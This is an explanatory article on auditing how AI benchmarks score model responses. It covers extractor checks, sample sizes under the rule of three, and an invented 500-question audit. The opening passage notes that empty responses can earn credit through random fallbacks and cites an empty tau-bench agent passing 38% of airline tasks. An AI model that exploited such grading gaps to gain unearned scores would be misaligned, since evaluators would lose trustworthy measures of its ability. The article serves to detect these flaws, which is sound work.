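Submitting empty responses is a good way to test an evaluation's scoring. If the answer extractor falls back to picking one of four options at random, empty responses score about 25%. On tau-bench, an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

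Next, the auditor re-scores stored responses from real models under at least two rules, such as the benchmark's own extractor and a language model. The best responses to read first are those on which the rules disagree. As a safeguard, Hasan and Lwowski ran their own wrapper alongside MMAD's released scoring code to check that both gave the same marks. The results differed for only one of five models, by 0.2 points. They also checked that each stored response was matched to the right question, because a one-line shift in the list would invalidate every mark after it.

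Two rules can agree and still both miss the same answer, so people also need to read a sample of responses that includes both passes and failures. Reading only failures can reveal correct answers marked wrong, but not wrong answers marked correct. The readers should record only what the model answered, without seeing the key or the grader's mark, as in Hasan and Lwowski's study of unreadable responses.

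The labels should be simple. On PMC-VQA, the medical benchmark, Hasan and Lwowski's human reader and LLM judge agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. They mostly disagreed about whether a response gave no answer or several. Both kinds of response deserve the same mark, and merging the two labels raised kappa to 0.95.

### How many responses to read

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't mean that there are none. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n randomly chosen responses is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

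(1 − r)^n = 0.05

For small r, the solution is close to r = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is often called the rule of three.

| Responses read, with no errors found | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 70 | 4.3% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

If an auditor finds no errors in 70 responses, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%, which is more than the gap between many models on a leaderboard. Halving that limit requires reading twice as many responses.

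The rule applies only to a random sample, so seventy responses from the easiest subject provide little evidence about the other subjects. It also applies separately to each model, because a grader's error rate can differ between models. If the readers find errors, the auditor needs a standard confidence interval for a proportion instead. For two errors in 100 responses, that interval is about 0.2% to 7%.

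### An audit of 500 questions

In this invented example, a benchmark has 500 science questions with four options each. Its released code marks 401 of a model's answers correct, for a score of 80.2%.

The auditor tests the grader before checking the key, because a grading fault can look just like a wrong key. In the first 100 GSM8K questions that the Stanford AI Lab checked, most of the invalid ones had grading problems. When the auditor submits the reference answers to the grader, 498 of 500 pass. The other two fail because their entries in the key have a stray space after the letter, which no response can match. Removing the spaces raises the model's score from 401 to 403.

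Random options score 25.8%, which is close enough to 25%. But an empty response scores 25.2% instead of zero, because the fallback picks an option at random. The model gave 12 responses without a readable answer, and three of them got a point by luck. The auditor changes the fallback to mark unreadable answers wrong, which leaves 400 correct.

The auditor then re-scores the same responses with a language model as the extractor and counts 410 correct. The two extractors give different results on 14 responses, so people read those. In nine, the old extractor had missed a correct answer. In two, it had credited a letter from the tested model's working. In the other three, the language model had supplied an answer that the tested model never gave. The corrected total is 400 + 9 − 2 = 407.

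To check the answer key, the auditor has eight models from several companies answer every question. On 40 questions, most of the models disagree with the key. Experts answer those 40 without seeing the key or the models' answers. They find that the key is wrong on 15 and that five have no single right answer, and they agree with the key on the other 20. Correcting the key on those 15 questions gives the evaluated model 12 more correct answers and removes two that had matched a wrong answer in the key. Dropping the five questions with no single right answer removes one more correct answer, leaving 416 correct out of 495.

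The experts also answer 100 random questions from the 460 that nobody flagged, and they agree with the key every time. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the 460 keys, or about 14, could still be wrong.

Finally, people read all 79 remaining failures, mixed with 70 randomly chosen passes. They find three failures in which the model gave the right answer in words that both extractors had missed, and no passes that should have been failures.

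| After this step | Correct | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released code | 401 | 500 | 80.2% |
| Remove stray spaces from the key | 403 | 500 | 80.6% |
| Mark unreadable responses wrong | 400 | 500 | 80.0% |
| Settle the extractors' disagreements | 407 | 500 | 81.4% |
| Correct 15 keys | 417 | 500 | 83.4% |
| Remove five unanswerable questions | 416 | 495 | 84.0% |
| Restore credit for three misread failures | 419 | 495 | 84.6% |

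The score rose by 4.4 points to 84.6%, but this may be too high because the auditor read every failure and only a sample of the passes. The auditor found no errors in the 70 passes sampled, which is still consistent with a false-credit rate of up to 4.3%, or about 18 of the 416 passes. Removing credit for those 18 would lower the score to 81.0%. If the auditor read 300 passes without finding an error, the upper limit would fall to about four false passes.

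The people in this example read 163 responses and answered 140 questions. An auditing agent could also check all 500 questions for a few hundred dollars at Wang and colleagues' prices, which is probably less than the experts' time would cost.

To compare models, the auditor has to repeat for each model the steps that depend on its responses. Correcting only one model's marks would give that model an unfair advantage.

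### What to report

A reader can't judge an audited score from the percentage alone. For the invented benchmark, the report could contain the following:

| Item | In the example |
|---|---|
| Denominator | 495 questions, after removing five |
| Non-compliance rate | 12 of 500 responses (2.4%), all marked wrong unless people found a clear answer |
| Scores under two rules | 80.0% with the benchmark's extractor and 82.0% with a language model, before the key corrections |
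| Extractor, matcher and fallback | The exact version of the code, with any prompt for a language model |
| Version of the key | Version 1.1, with a log of the 15 new answers, two removed spaces and five removed questions |
| Remaining uncertainty | No false credit in 70 passes, so up to about 4% |
| Older models | Scores under version 1.1, or a note that they used version 1.0 |

Hasan and Lwowski recommend reporting the non-compliance rate for every benchmark, along with scores under at least two rules. If the scores are close, the choice of rule matters little. Berriche and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers release code that runs the complete evaluation and report invalid responses. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing scores that exclude the flagged tasks alongside the original scores.

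The code matters because scoring rules change without notice. MMMU's extractor searches the whole response, while the one for its successor, MMMU-Pro, searches only the text after the last "Answer:". Hasan and Lwowski found the change in the code, but neither benchmark's paper mentions it. Someone comparing a model's scores on the two benchmarks could wrongly attribute part of the gap to a difference in difficulty.

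After correcting a benchmark, its makers should also update the scores of older models. Otherwise a new model scored with the corrected key can seem better than an old one that lost points to the errors. Re-scoring the stored responses is enough unless a question has been reworded. In that case, each model has to answer the question again, which may be impossible for withdrawn models. Their old scores can stay on the leaderboard, labeled with the benchmark version, but shouldn't be ranked with the new ones.

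These checks are much easier if evaluators keep every response and its mark. Berriche and colleagues put their results in Every Eval Ever, a public repository for evaluation data, as did Land and Bikel. Anyone with the marks for each question can rerun the IRT analysis as stronger models appear, without paying for extra model runs. Rechecking a grader also requires the full responses, the prompts and the generation settings.
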